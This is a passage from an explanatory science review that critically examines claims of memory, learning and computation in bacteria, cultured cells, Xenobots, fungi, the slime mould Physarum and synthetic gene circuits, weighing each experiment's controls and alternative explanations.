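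The preprint uses the phrase "learning-like behavior", which is more cautious than the university's headline. The change does meet the broad definition of learning. Kratz points out that the model has the same structure as a recurrent neural network, a type of AI model that uses its own earlier output as input. But many systems with feedback can be written in that form, including some that don't learn.

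A single change in conditions can affect cells for much longer. *Emergent Simplicities in the Living Histories of Individual Cells* (2024) describes bacteria that took many tens of generations to adapt to new conditions. Individual cells jumped from a lower growth rate to a higher one at random times, so the population's average growth rate rose gradually. Similarly, when a group of *Stentor* habituates, its overall response declines gradually as individual cells suddenly become less responsive at different times.

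### Microbes that prepare for what usually comes next

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it gets warmer and soon runs out of oxygen. In 2008, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie reported that warmth alone changes the bacteria's gene expression much as a lack of oxygen does, as though the cells were preparing to lose oxygen. The researchers then grew bacteria in conditions that broke the usual relation between temperature and oxygen. In fewer than 100 generations, the bacteria's responses to temperature and oxygen had become partly separate. The researchers called this a form of associative learning.

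Mitchell and colleagues found two further examples in 2009. In the gut, *E. coli* usually encounters the sugar lactose before maltose. Lactose switches on some of the genes for using maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on the genes for using lactose. Yeast in fermenting wine experiences heat first and other stresses, including oxidative damage, later. Exposure to an earlier stress helped yeast survive a later one, but not the other way round. This asymmetry matters because if stress simply made yeast hardier in general, the protection would work in both directions.

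A bacterium raised in a laboratory flask responds to warmth as it would to a loss of oxygen, even though it has never been in a gut. This response comes from the links between its genes, which it inherited. It resembles Pavlovian conditioning, with warmth as the bell and the loss of oxygen as the food. Unlike a trained dog, though, the cell has no known way to unlearn the response after warmth comes a few times without a loss of oxygen.

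The evolution experiments support this interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues found that *E. coli* grown for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose had largely lost the anticipatory response. Making proteins for a sugar that never arrives wastes resources, so a mutant that doesn't make them has an advantage. Selection could also have worked within the 100 generations of the temperature experiment, although the advantage would have to be large. A mutant that grows 20% faster and starts as one cell in a million makes up half the culture after about 100 generations.

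So the lineage acquired the association, in the sense in which Watson and Szathmáry describe evolution as learning. Whether preparing benefits the cell depends on how reliable the signal is. If preparing uses up the equivalent of two minutes' growth and saves a 20-minute lag when the change comes, it is worthwhile as long as the change follows the signal more than 10% of the time.

A cell might in principle learn such regularities within its own lifetime. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, showed this in a model of metabolism. In many metabolic pathways, a product slows its own production, and a simple extension of this arrangement could learn how an environment fluctuates and use that information. Nobody has shown a bacterium doing this with two arbitrary signals. Sorek and colleagues advise anyone who looks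 for it to choose signals that are related in nature, because animals also learn some associations far more easily than others. Rats, for example, link sickness with a taste much more easily than with a tone.

### Spaced pulses in human cells

Gelber reported that widely spaced trials left a longer-lasting response in *Paramecium*, like the spacing effect in animals. In 2024, Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University tested for a similar effect in two laboratory lines of human cells that are not neurons, one from kidney tissue and one from a tumour of nerve tissue. Both lines carried an added gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The protein CREB, which neurons need for long-term memory, controlled this gene, so the glow showed how active CREB had recently been.

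To imitate training, the researchers gave the cells chemicals that switch on signalling pathways involved in memory. Some cells received four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, and others received one 12-minute pulse. The spaced pulses made the cells glow more strongly and for longer, although the total exposure was the same. They also produced stronger and longer-lasting activity in CREB and in ERK, an enzyme that relays signals to CREB. Blocking either ERK or CREB removed the advantage of spacing. The ERK result is more informative, because CREB controls the luciferase gene, so blocking CREB would reduce the glow whatever the schedule.

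Spaced training also ended later, with the last of the four pulses finishing 42 minutes after the start, compared with 12 minutes for the single pulse. If the glow halves every two hours, finishing 30 minutes later would by itself make it about 19% brighter at any given time afterwards. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because ERK and CREB activity was stronger as well as later. The pathway may also respond mainly to the start of a pulse, so that the last part of a long pulse adds little. Two leaky integrators in series, as in the models of *Stentor*, can likewise make spaced stimuli leave a larger trace.

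The finding is good evidence that the spacing effect in animals could come partly from chemistry inside single cells, but weaker evidence that kidney cells learn. The researchers measured how long the added gene stayed active, not whether the cells later responded differently to a new stimulus, and they did not pair two stimuli. The chemicals they used acted directly on the signalling pathways, whereas a cell in the body would receive hormones or other signals from outside. The cells were also long-lived laboratory strains, so ordinary kidney cells might behave differently.

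### Memory in Xenobots

Animal cells in an unfamiliar arrangement may also keep a record of what happened to them. Xenobots are small moving clusters of cells from frog embryos. The simplest kind forms from a piece of the embryo's outer layer, without added genes or sculpting, and swims with tiny beating hairs called cilia. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers briefly exposed such Xenobots to either an extract of frog embryo cells or ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy.

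Both stimuli changed the Xenobots' paths and the flow of water around them, although their cilia kept beating as before. The stimuli also changed the timing and location of calcium signals across the clusters. Each stimulus left a different long-term pattern in the Xenobots' gene expression and physiology, so these patterns carry some information about which stimulus the Xenobots received, not just that they had been disturbed.

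The movement experiments used only four Xenobots for the extract and five for ATP. The lasting changes could also be part of an ordinary response to wounds, because damaged cells leak ATP and an extract of embryo cells contains much of what broken cells would release. A test of learning would give ATP to Xenobots previously exposed to it, to Xenobots exposed only to the extract, and to Xenobots exposed to neither. If the first group moved differently from the other two, the trace would affect behaviour as well as gene expression.

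## What have fungi and slime moulds been shown to remember and compute?

Slime moulds are not fungi, although biologists once grouped them together. *Physarum polycephalum*, the species used in nearly all the experiments, belongs with the amoebae. It is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several square metres, and it crawls towards food. Fungi grow as fine threads and can't crawl. But both have bodies made of connected tubes or threads, some of which thicken while others shrink, so the body's shape can be a record of past events.

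### How a mycelium grows and moves

A fungal thread, or hypha, grows at its tip, branches, and fuses with other hyphae. The resulting network is a mycelium, and a mushroom is its fruiting body. Some fungi that rot wood on the forest floor bundle their hyphae into cords, which carry carbon and nutrients between pieces of wood. In laboratory trays, carbon has travelled 18 centimetres in 20 minutes.

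When a mycelium growing from one piece of wood finds another that is large enough, the cords between them thicken and many of the unconnected hyphae die back. The fungus may eventually abandon the first piece, so it can move to new wood by growing.

Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy (2019) studied *Phanerochaete velutina*, a common fungus in British woods, in *Ecological memory and relocation decisions in fungal mycelial networks*. They put a block of beech containing the fungus on a tray of soil. Once the mycelium had grown out about 6 centimetres, they placed a fresh block, the bait, at its edge. They used three sizes of original block and six sizes of bait, with ten trays for each combination. After 48 days, they took out the original blocks, cleaned the hyphae off the surface, and moved the blocks to fresh soil. Eight days later, the fungus had regrown from 67% of them.

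Regrowth was rare if the bait had been 16 cubic centimetres or more, whatever the size of the original block. The researchers describe this as a decision to migrate. A simpler explanation is that a large bait drew so much material out of the old block that too little remained to grow. The researchers did not check whether the fungus in those blocks was still alive.

The claim about memory concerns the direction of regrowth. Fukasawa and colleagues reported more regrowth overall from the side that had faced the bait, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the 18 combinations, and chance alone could produce about one. Their regression is better evidence. A mycelium with 10 percentage points more of its growth on the bait side in the first tray had about 5 points more on that side in the second.

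This could happen without the fungus storing any information about the bait. The side of the block that faced the bait may have contained more hyphae, which would produce more regrowth. The researchers raise this possibility and argue that it would still be a kind of memory. That is true in a broad sense of the word, but a difference in hyphae wouldn't show that the fungus had changed how it responds to anything.

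The bait may not have caused the lopsided growth. The original block was only 5 centimetres from one wall of the tray, so the mycelium had already run out of room on that side when the researchers added the bait. It would probably have grown more on the other side even without bait, but the experiment had no trays without bait to check this. Fukasawa and colleagues say it would be inappropriate to conclude that the fungus remembered where the bait was.

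In *An experimental approach to study foraging memory in ectomycorrhizal mycelium*, Parise, De Oliveira and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the problem of leftover hyphae. They grew *Laccaria bicolor*, a fungus that lives on tree roots, in dishes of nutrient jelly. Some dishes had half a dried pea on one side of the fungus, some had one on each side, and some had none. They then moved a small disc from the centre of each culture to a new dish. The hyphae had to grow down through the disc before they could spread, which should have reduced any advantage of having more hyphae on one side.

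The researchers measured asymmetry as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the areas of growth on the two sides. A value of 1 would mean all the growth was on the pea's side. The group averages stayed between −0.03 and 0.03 throughout the 27 days of measurement, so there was no sign of memory. However, the fungus hadn't grown towards the pea while it was there, so it may have had no preference to remember. A better test would use *P. velutina*, or another fungus that clearly grows towards its food.

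The same experiment did produce a different apparent memory. Cultures that had been near a pea later developed about 13 raised ridges, compared with about 7 in the others. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment and moved only the fungus, without the jelly beneath it. Something from the peas had probably soaked into the jelly, so, as with Gelber's *Paramecium*, the trace may have been in the surroundings instead of the organism.

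### Does a fungus recognise a shape?

In a later experiment, Fukasawa, Hamano and colleagues placed blocks containing *P. velutina* in either a circle or a cross and let the fungus grow for 116 days (*Spatial resource arrangement influences both network structures and activity of fungal mycelia*, 2024). In the circle, the number of cords attached to a block did not depend significantly on its position. In the cross, the outer blocks had more cords than the inner ones. The researchers suggested that this "might be a form of recognition", according to ScienceAlert's *this fungus appears to be able to recognize shapes study shows*.

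We would expect this pattern if each part of the mycelium responded only to its immediate surroundings. The blocks in a circle all have similar surroundings, so they should gain similar numbers of cords. In a cross, the outer blocks border more open soil than the inner ones. To show that the fungus responds to the whole shape, researchers would have to keep one block's neighbours the same, rearrange the distant blocks, and see whether the number of cords on that block changed.

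In 1970, Ortega and Gamow reported habituation in *Phycomyces*, a mould whose tall spore-bearing stalk briefly grows faster when the light gets brighter. The response weakened as they repeated the stimulus. But *Phycomyces* also adjusts its sensitivity to suit the general level of light, much as eyes do, so the weakening might have been sensory adaptation rather than habituation. A good check would be whether a different stimulus, such as stretching the stalk, still produced a full response.

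### Electrical spikes and the "language" of fungi

Fungi also produce small changes in voltage. In *On spiking behaviour of oyster fungi Pleurotus djamor*, Adamatzky (2018) recorded voltage spikes from the fruiting bodies of an oyster mushroom, sometimes about 2.6 minutes apart and sometimes about 14. When he heated one fruiting body with a flame, its unheated neighbours spiked before it did, which suggests that its spike did not trigger theirs.

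Adamatzky (2022) took the argument much further in *Language of fungi derived from their electrical spiking activity*. He pushed pairs of needle electrodes into four species of fungi, or into the material they were growing on, and recorded for between one and a half and five days. He grouped successive spikes into the same "word" if the gap between them was no longer than a threshold. He tried two thresholds, the species' average gap and twice that.

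The last row of this table shows what the same rule would give for spikes that occur completely at random:

| Source of spikes | Average gap | Spikes per "word", one average gap | Spikes per "word", two average gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar fungus | 116 minutes | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Enoki | 102 minutes | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Split gill fungus | 41 minutes | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Ghost fungus | 92 minutes | 3.3 | 7.0 |
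| Random timing | Any | 2.7 | 7.4 |

Adamatzky compared these figures with the average length of words in English (4.8 letters) and Russian (6). But the threshold largely determines the result, and random spikes give word lengths in a similar range. The fungal words are longer than random ones at the shorter threshold, so the spikes seem to be clustered. A period of faster growth or of interference with the electrodes could cause this clustering without any message.

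The reported vocabulary of up to 50 words is only a count of different word lengths, because Adamatzky classified words solely by how many spikes they contained. He calls this classification "quite a primitive" one, and he assumed from the start that fungi use spikes to communicate.

In a 2024 critique quoted in Language Log's *Mushroom language?*, Blatt, Pullum and colleagues argue that the signals show none of the characteristics of language and may not even come from the fungus. Small vibrations, or a slow drift of the electrode's tip, can change the recorded voltage. In the 1970s, a polygraph expert put electrodes in yogurt and recorded swings of a few millivolts to several tens of millivolts, which he took for communication among bacteria. The average fungal spikes were smaller, between 0.007 and 0.3 millivolts. *Harnessing Fungi Signaling in Living Composites* adds that gels and agar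 can themselves create voltages.

### Better recordings

Newer experiments have made it much more likely that fungi produce electrical signals. Buffi, Giangaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of electrical signals in fungal mycelia in response to external stimuli*, grew the mould *Fusarium oxysporum* on a circuit board inside a metal box that blocks outside interference. People walking past and window shades closing had affected earlier recordings made with the same type of instrument but without a box. The researchers put spores on one of two gold electrodes a centimetre apart and waited for the hyphae to reach the other. The signal changed after about four days, when they expected the hyphae to arrive, and its power was about 17 times that of the signal from electrodes without fungus.

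That comparison has a weakness, because the hyphae formed a physical bridge between two drops of liquid and the electrodes without fungus had no bridge. A damp thread might also have changed the signal. Poisoning the fungus could help to settle this, but the results were unclear. The signal was 74% weaker in cultures treated with cycloheximide, one of the protein-blocking drugs used on *Stentor*, than in untreated cultures, but with only three cultures in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

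*Microelectrode array measurements of fungal mycelium reveal growth-associated electrical activity* (Ablonczy, Patranabish and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it uses recordings from 59 tiny electrodes under one growing colony of *Ganoderma lucidum*. Activity rose at three selected electrodes in the order the colony's edge reached them, then slowly declined. By the end, the average voltage was 16.3 microvolts at electrodes near visible growth and 6.1 at the others, although the two groups had started at about the same level. An array without fungus stayed quiet. Interference from the room would have affected all the electrodes at once, so it can't explain this pattern.

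The result also suggests an ordinary source for the signals. Growing hyphae take in charged particles at their tips and release them further back, and fluctuations in this flow could produce spikes. Buffi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the signals carry information. The 2026 review *Fungal Frontiers in (Bio)sensing* also describes their function as unresolved.

If fungi use spikes to communicate, the spikes should travel. Adamatzky (2026), in *Propagation of electrical spike trains in substrates colonised by oyster fungi*, reports that they do, at about 0.7 centimetres per minute. He recorded for 15 days from eight pairs of electrodes in a line, and spikes typically appeared at each pair about 180 seconds after the one before. When he shuffled the times of the spikes, the pattern disappeared. This shows that the order was not random, but a disturbance moving through the damp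 material could also have produced it, and he describes no recording from material without fungus.

A more basic problem is that Adamatzky's method, as he describes it, could not have found most of the longer delays he reports. He reports that the delay kept growing with distance across all eight pairs, but he matched spikes only if they occurred within 300 seconds of each other. At 180 seconds per step, a spike would need 360 seconds to travel two steps.

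Another approach is to look for the part of a fungus where electrical changes happen first. *Electrical integrity and week-long oscillation in fungal mycelia* describes a recording of more than 100 days from one wood-rotting species. For the first 60 days, voltage changes where the fungus had found wood helped to predict later changes elsewhere. A signal spreading from the wood could explain this, but so could a flow of nutrients that alters the voltage along the way. To show that a signal carries information, researchers would need to block it without blocking the nutrients and see whether distant hyphae stopped responding to the wood.

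### Does the mushroom compute, or the apparatus?

Some engineers want to use fungal material as an electronic part, usually a memristor, which is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. When the voltage across a memristor repeatedly rises and falls, the current shows a form of hysteresis: it follows one curve on the way up and another on the way down, and the two cross at zero. *A Method for Growing Bio-memristors from Slime Mold* (Miranda and Braund, 2017) describes how to make memristors from the slime mould *Physarum*.

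LaRocco, Tahmina and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable memristors from shiitake mycelium for high-frequency bioelectronics*, made memristors from shiitake. They grew the fungus on seeds, wheat germ and hay, dried it in the sun for about a week, and then sprayed it lightly with water. They ran electrical tests on four samples. With a 5-volt signal at 10 cycles per second, the current-voltage curve was a 95% match to that of an ideal memristor. At 200 cycles per second, the match was about 50%, and the samples behaved more like capacitors, which store charge.

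The headline result was a memory that worked at 5,850 cycles per second with 90% accuracy. In that test, a small computer sent a pulse through two samples connected in series, measured the voltage between them, and recorded "on" if that voltage was above a threshold the researchers had chosen. Each cycle lasted about 0.17 milliseconds, so the material had to hold a trace for less than that. Since the samples had behaved like capacitors at much lower speeds, the trace may have been ordinary stored charge. The accuracy figure also depends on the rest of the equipment, because the researchers counted timing errors and garbled readings from the computer as mistakes.

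LaRocco and colleagues don't mention a control made from the same seeds and hay without the fungus. Damp plant material also conducts electricity, so it's unclear how much the shiitake contributed. They also didn't test whether the dried fungus was alive. The fungus at most stored a brief trace, while the computer supplied the input, the timing and the threshold that turned a voltage into an answer. The device could still be useful, because a computer needs memory as well as logic, but its performance is weak evidence of what a living mycelium can compute.

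### How *Physarum* finds a short path

*Physarum* does more of the work itself. Its outer layer is a gel containing actin and myosin, the proteins that make muscles contract. The gel squeezes rhythmically, and this pushes the liquid inside through a network of tubes. For a tube of radius R and length L, the flow is:

Q = πR⁴·ΔP/(8μL)

Here ΔP is the pressure difference between the ends, and μ is the liquid's viscosity. Doubling the radius increases the flow 16-fold, while doubling the length halves it.

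In 2007, Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki proposed a model of a slime mould in which tubes with a strong flow thicken and tubes with a weak flow shrink. Suppose two equally wide tubes connect the same two pieces of food, and one is twice as long as the other. The short tube carries two-thirds of the flow. If each tube's capacity then adjusts to match its flow, the short tube will have twice the capacity of the long one. Because it is also half as long, it will carry 80% of the flow. The next two adjustments raise its share to 89% and then 94%. The long tube eventually disappears, although no part of the organism has measured or compared the two routes.

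In the best-known experiment on *Physarum*, in 2000, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth let the slime mould fill a small maze and then put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and formed a single thick tube between the two pieces of food. At one fork it always kept the route that was about a fifth shorter. At another, where the two routes differed by only about 2%, it kept either one. Because it already filled every corridor, it only had to withdraw from some of them and did not have to explore the maze as a rat would.

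It seems fair to call this computation. The walls and the food are the input, the remaining tube is the output, and the input reliably determines the output as long as the routes differ enough. People set the problem and read the answer, but the organism does the processing. Similar rules let it build larger networks. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* notes that researchers have likened these networks to the Tokyo subway. But a network that shrinks its weakest tubes may lose a useful one early on, so it will not always find the best solution.

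*Physarum* also leaves a trail of slime as it crawls, and it avoids areas where it detects slime. In 2012, Reid and colleagues placed *Physarum* behind a U-shaped barrier with food on the other side. On clean agar, 96% of the slime moulds reached the food, compared with 33% when slime already covered the whole surface and they could not distinguish their own trails. This trace is outside the organism, but the organism can still use it because it both makes the slime and responds to it.

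### Expecting the cold

In 2008, Saigusa, Tero, Nakagaki and Kuramoto exposed crawling *Physarum* to three short spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. The researchers then kept the conditions favourable, but it still tended to slow down when a fourth spell would have come.

They explained this with a model containing many internal rhythms of different speeds. The rhythms are like a row of playground swings with ropes of different lengths. If someone pushes all the swings once every three seconds, the ones that naturally take three seconds swing furthest and keep going after the pushing stops. Similarly, regular cold spells could line up the rhythms in the cell that match their timing, and the cell would then keep a trace of the interval for a while without counting.

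If a cold spell merely restarted one natural rhythm, *Physarum* would slow down after the same delay however far apart the spells had been. Ruling this out requires showing that the delay changes with the interval between spells. Even if it does, this isn't Pavlovian conditioning, because there is only one stimulus. An independent repeat in which observers don't know the schedule would be valuable, since knowing when a slowdown is due may make them more likely to see one.

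### Habituation that passes from cell to cell

The evidence for habituation is stronger. In 2016, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour made *Physarum* cross a bridge once a day to reach food. For some, the bridge contained quinine, a bitter substance that *Physarum* avoids. Those slime moulds crossed slowly at first, but faster over five days. After two days with plain bridges, they were slow on quinine again. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the three groups as 68, 82 and 100.

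Fatigue doesn't explain why the slime moulds crossed faster, because it would have slowed them down. A general loss of sensitivity doesn't explain it either. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, reports that slime moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa.

Later in 2016, Vogel and Dussutour reported that the habituation could pass from one slime mould to another. When two slime moulds touch, they can fuse into one. The researchers fused some that had got used to salt with others that had never been exposed to it, and then separated them. Afterwards, the inexperienced ones crossed salty bridges readily, but only if the pair had stayed fused for about three hours, long enough for a tube to form between them.

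The fused cells may have just shared salt. In 2019, Boussard and colleagues found that *Physarum* absorbs sodium during training, and that it retains both the sodium and the habituation through a month of dormancy. Untrained cells also became habituated after being made to absorb sodium for two hours, without any bridge training. So for salt, at least, the memory trace is probably the sodium itself. This is still memory, and it explains why the habituation is specific to one substance and why it transfers between cells, but it is much simpler than one cell passing a learned instruction to another.

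*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network*, from a different laboratory, repeats the original result, reporting habituation to quinine after four days of training. During training, the slime moulds' tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh. The behaviour changed when the researchers disrupted the network, so they argue that stored quinine can't fully explain the habituation. But cutting tubes also injures the cell and alters the flow inside it. The fair comparison is with untrained slime moulds whose networks have been cut in the same way.

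Nishi and colleagues explain the basic behaviour with a simple model in which the cell's speed is proportional to the pressure at its rear minus the pressure at its front. Quinine acts at the front and slows the cell. A chemical that controls the pressure spreads between front and rear, so the rear pressure also changes and can retain a trace of the exposure until the next day. With fitted parameters, the model reproduced the faster crossings, the recovery, and the normal speed on plain bridges, with a typical error of about 0.9 hours. A leftover pressure imbalance could therefore be enough to produce the behaviour, though the model doesn't show that the real cell works this way.

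### A record in the width of tubes

The mesh of tubes can also store where food was. In 2021, Kramar and Alim observed that when a *Physarum* network met food at one spot, tubes leading towards the food widened and others shrank. The difference remained after the food was gone. They proposed that food makes the cell release a substance that softens the tube walls, and that tubes widen more where the flow delivers more of it. Wider tubes then carry more of whatever the cell releases next time, so an earlier meal influences how the network responds to a later one.

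Kramar and Alim call this a version of associative memory for flow networks. It resembles the pattern storage of a Hopfield network more than a learned link between two stimuli, because no other stimulus has come to signal the food. They inferred the softening substance from a model and from how the tubes changed, but did not identify it. Once someone does, releasing a little of it at a spot without food would test their explanation directly. If they are right, the tubes leading there should widen, and the organism should later behave as though it had eaten there.

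## How do gene circuits and microbial consortia compute with analog signals?

Like *Physarum*, gene circuits can compute with continuous quantities, in their case protein concentrations. Engineers have made cells add, multiply, take ratios and sort simple patterns this way. Nearly all of these experiments use cells with added genes, and most of the cells do not learn.

### Arithmetic with proteins

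Addition is the easiest operation. If two genes make the same protein, the cell's total production is the sum of what the two genes make (Sarpeshkar, 2014, *Analog synthetic biology*). This adds the input signals accurately only when they are weak, because a gene's response levels off as its input rises. In a Hill function with n = 1, where K is the signal that gives half the maximum production, doubling a signal from 0.1K to 0.2K raises production from 9% to 17% of the maximum, which is almost double, but doubling it from 2K to 4K raises production only from 67% to 80%.

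A promoter, the stretch of DNA where transcription of a gene begins, can multiply two inputs if it is active only when two different activators are attached to it. If one is attached 30% of the time and the other 50%, independently of each other, the promoter is active 15% of the time. A circuit can subtract one input from another by having the first activate a gene and the second repress it.

To compare a total with a threshold, a cell needs a steep response. Suppose two inputs each have strength 0 or 1, and the cell passes their sum s through a Hill function with n = 4:

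output = s⁴/(K⁴ + s⁴)

| Inputs present | Sum | Output with K = 1.5 | Output with K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Both | 2 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

With K = 1.5, the output is high only when both inputs are present, so the circuit is roughly an AND gate. With K = 0.5, one input is enough, so the circuit is roughly an OR gate. A mutation that changes how tightly a protein binds to the promoter can change K and could therefore turn one gate into the other.

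The AND gate is more fragile than the OR gate. Its output rises from 0.17 to 0.29 if a single input is 20% too strong, and falls from 0.76 to 0.56 if both inputs are 20% too weak. The OR gate still gives 0.87 for one input that is 20% too weak.

The inputs can also have different weights. If one input makes a cell produce three times as much protein as another, it counts three times as much in the sum. A perceptron, one of the simplest artificial neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a threshold or an S-shaped curve. A single perceptron can't compute XOR (one input but not both), because if either input alone is enough to pass the threshold, the two together will pass it by even more. XOR therefore needs at least two layers.

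### Responding to a wide range

An ordinary gene responds to only a limited range of signal levels. With a Hill coefficient (n) of 1, its output rises from 10% to 90% of the maximum as the signal increases 81-fold, and changes little outside that range. Cells often encounter wider ranges, so a logarithmic response is useful, in which the output rises by the same amount each time the signal increases tenfold.

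*A biochemical logarithmic sensor with broad dynamic range* proposes a simple way to do this, which is to add together several reactions that are sensitive to different ranges. For example, three genes with K at 1, 100 and 10,000 would give these totals:

| Signal | One gene, K = 100 | Sum of the three genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.00 |
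| 10,000 | 0.99 | 2.49 |

In *Synthetic analog computation in living cells* (2013), Daniel, Rubens and colleagues used feedback to obtain a logarithmic response to arabinose in *E. coli*. Arabinose is a sugar that activates the transcription factor AraC. Normally the response levels off both because nearly all the AraC already has arabinose attached and because the activated AraC fills the available sites on the DNA.

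The researchers addressed both problems with two plasmids. Each cell has only a few copies of the first, on which AraC activates its own gene, so more arabinose leads to more AraC for the arabinose to activate. The second plasmid is present in many copies and carries a gene for a red fluorescent protein and extra binding sites for AraC. These sites take up some of the AraC, which also weakens the feedback.

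The fluorescence followed the curve ln(1 + x), where x is the scaled arabinose concentration, over more than three orders of magnitude. The range was much narrower without the feedback, and also narrower when the second plasmid had binding sites for a different transcription factor.

A similar circuit responded to the bacterial signal AHL. In one version, the researchers could vary the number of copies of the feedback plasmid. With few copies, the response was logarithmic over nearly four orders of magnitude, but with many copies it covered only about two and looked more like a switch. Positive feedback can therefore produce a graded or a switch-like response, depending on its strength.

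Daniel and colleagues then combined two logarithmic circuits that make the same fluorescent protein. Because ln a + ln b = ln(ab), their total output gives the logarithm of the product of the inputs, and this worked over about two orders of magnitude. In another circuit, which worked over three to four orders of magnitude, arabinose increased the output while AHL reduced it, giving the logarithm of the ratio, ln a − ln b = ln(a/b).

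Daniel and colleagues report how closely the curves fit and the standard errors from three experiments, each measuring 50,000 cells, but they don't give an overall percentage error for the arithmetic. Small standard errors mean that the population's average is reliable, but individual cells can still differ a great deal. A logarithmic scale also turns small errors in the output into larger errors in the estimated input. If the output's full range represents three orders of magnitude of input, an error of 5% of that range changes the estimated input by about 40%.

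### The price of precision

Random variation in the number of molecules limits how precise a cell's arithmetic can be. If a cell has N copies of a protein on average and they appear independently, the typical variation is √N copies. This is 10% of the average for 100 copies and 1% for 10,000, so making the number ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many molecules. Protein numbers in real cells usually vary more than this because cells make proteins in bursts.

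Sarpeshkar estimated what a yeast cell would need to add two numbers. An analog adder needs two genes, however precise it is. A digital adder for N-bit numbers needs 17N − 7 different proteins, or 163 for ten bits (a precision of about one part in a thousand). In his calculation, the analog adder uses less energy up to nearly ten bits. At that precision, either method would use almost the cell's entire energy supply. He thinks cells probably combine many analog computations with a precision of only two to five bits each.

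The crossover point depends on his assumption that a digital "1" takes 20,000 protein molecules for the gates to work reliably. With 2,000 molecules, digital addition becomes more efficient than analog addition above about seven bits. Still, cells seldom need such precision, and building more than a hundred separate gates is itself a serious obstacle.

Daniel and colleagues make a less convincing case for analog circuits when they compare their circuit with a test-tube DNA computer, because the two devices do different jobs. The circuit does use fewer parts, with two transcription factors compared to the computer's 130 DNA strands. But the DNA computer calculates square roots (x^0.5) as digits, while the circuit computes roughly x^0.7 and produces a graded curve.

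Faster computation also uses more energy, because the cell must destroy and replace proteins more quickly. Daniel and colleagues exposed cells to the input chemicals for more than four hours before measuring the result.

Gene circuits can also combine analog and digital steps. Rubens, Selvaggio and Lu (2016), in *Synthetic mixed-signal computation in living cells*, describe a framework for building comparator gene circuits that do this. A cell could use graded signals for arithmetic and a steep response for the final yes-or-no decision.

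### Circuits modelled on neural networks

Several groups have built perceptrons and similar networks from biological parts. Li, Rizik and colleagues divided a network among several strains of *E. coli* (*Synthetic neural-like computing in microbial consortia for pattern recognition*, 2021). Rizik, Danial and colleagues put similar circuits inside single bacteria (*Synthetic neuromorphic computing in living cells*, 2022). Chen, Linton and colleagues built a network from interacting proteins in human cells (*A synthetic protein-level neural network in mammalian cells*, 2024).

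| Circuit | What the weights are | Who set them | How accurate it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Promoter strengths, which determine how much signalling chemical each strain makes | The researchers, by choice or with a computer algorithm | Correct for all 12 four-bit patterns and all 10 distinct letter cases tested |
| Rizik and colleagues | How steeply the output depends on each input | The researchers, by choosing promoters and chemical doses | Errors of 9% for an average, 10% for a minimum and 23% for a maximum |
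| Chen and colleagues | Relative amounts of the proteins that receive each input | The researchers, by choosing how much DNA to deliver | The output favoured the larger input but was graded; about 95% correct in simulations with inputs 20% apart |

In the consortium, "sender" bacteria respond to an input chemical by making a signalling chemical. Senders with stronger promoters make more of it. "Receiver" bacteria fluoresce if the total amount of signalling chemical is high enough.

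For the first test, Li and colleagues chose weights of 450, 3,500, 900 and 3,500. The pattern 1011 then totals 450 + 900 + 3,500 = 4,850, which should activate the receivers, while 0100 totals 3,500 and should not. They tested 12 of the 16 possible patterns, leaving out the four whose totals were too close to the threshold. The perfect score therefore applies only to patterns that the chosen weights could separate well.

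Even these patterns were not all easy to separate. Totals of 3,500 and 4,850 would give outputs of only 0.42 and 0.58 in a Hill function with n = 2 and K midway between the two totals on a logarithmic scale. Li and colleagues raised the receivers' Hill exponent from about 0.8 to 2 by adding positive feedback.

The second test used the letters z, v and n, each drawn on a grid of nine squares. Each letter had one clean version and nine versions with one wrong square, making 30 patterns in all. The researchers used a computer algorithm to find suitable weights. Many combinations of pattern and weights produced the same total, so the researchers needed to test only ten cases in bacteria. As expected, four gave a high output and six gave a low one.

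A researcher represented each square of the picture with a separate culture of sender bacteria, added the input chemical to the right cultures, and mixed them after they had grown. The receiver bacteria then responded to the total amount of signalling chemical. The cells did the weighting, adding and thresholding, but they did not detect the shape of a letter, because the researcher had turned the picture into chemicals for them.

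Weights can also be negative, so that an input lowers the total. According to *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning*, a 2025 review, test-tube networks made of DNA have classified patterns of up to 100 bits but lacked negative weights because concentrations can't fall below zero. Li and colleagues achieved negative weights by making a promoter that the input chemical switches off.

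Rizik and colleagues' circuits multiply inputs instead of adding them. For two inputs, the quantity that the circuit compares with a threshold is:

y = B·x₁^n₁·x₂^n₂

ln y = ln B + n₁·ln x₁ + n₂·ln x₂

The second line is a perceptron's weighted sum, applied to logarithms. The exponents n₁ and n₂ are the weights, and B shifts the total up or down. With suitable settings, the output approximated the smaller of two inputs, the larger, or their average. The minimum and maximum are graded versions of AND and OR, respectively.

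The errors in the table are for logarithms of the inputs, after the researchers had rescaled them and corrected for an offset in the output. For the minimum and maximum, that offset depends on one of the inputs, so the fluorescence alone doesn't give the answer.

One of their circuits behaved like OR without AHL and like AND with 0.34 micromolar AHL, much as in the example with different values of K. The AHL made the cell produce a protein that captures the activator of the output gene, so one input was no longer enough to turn that gene on.

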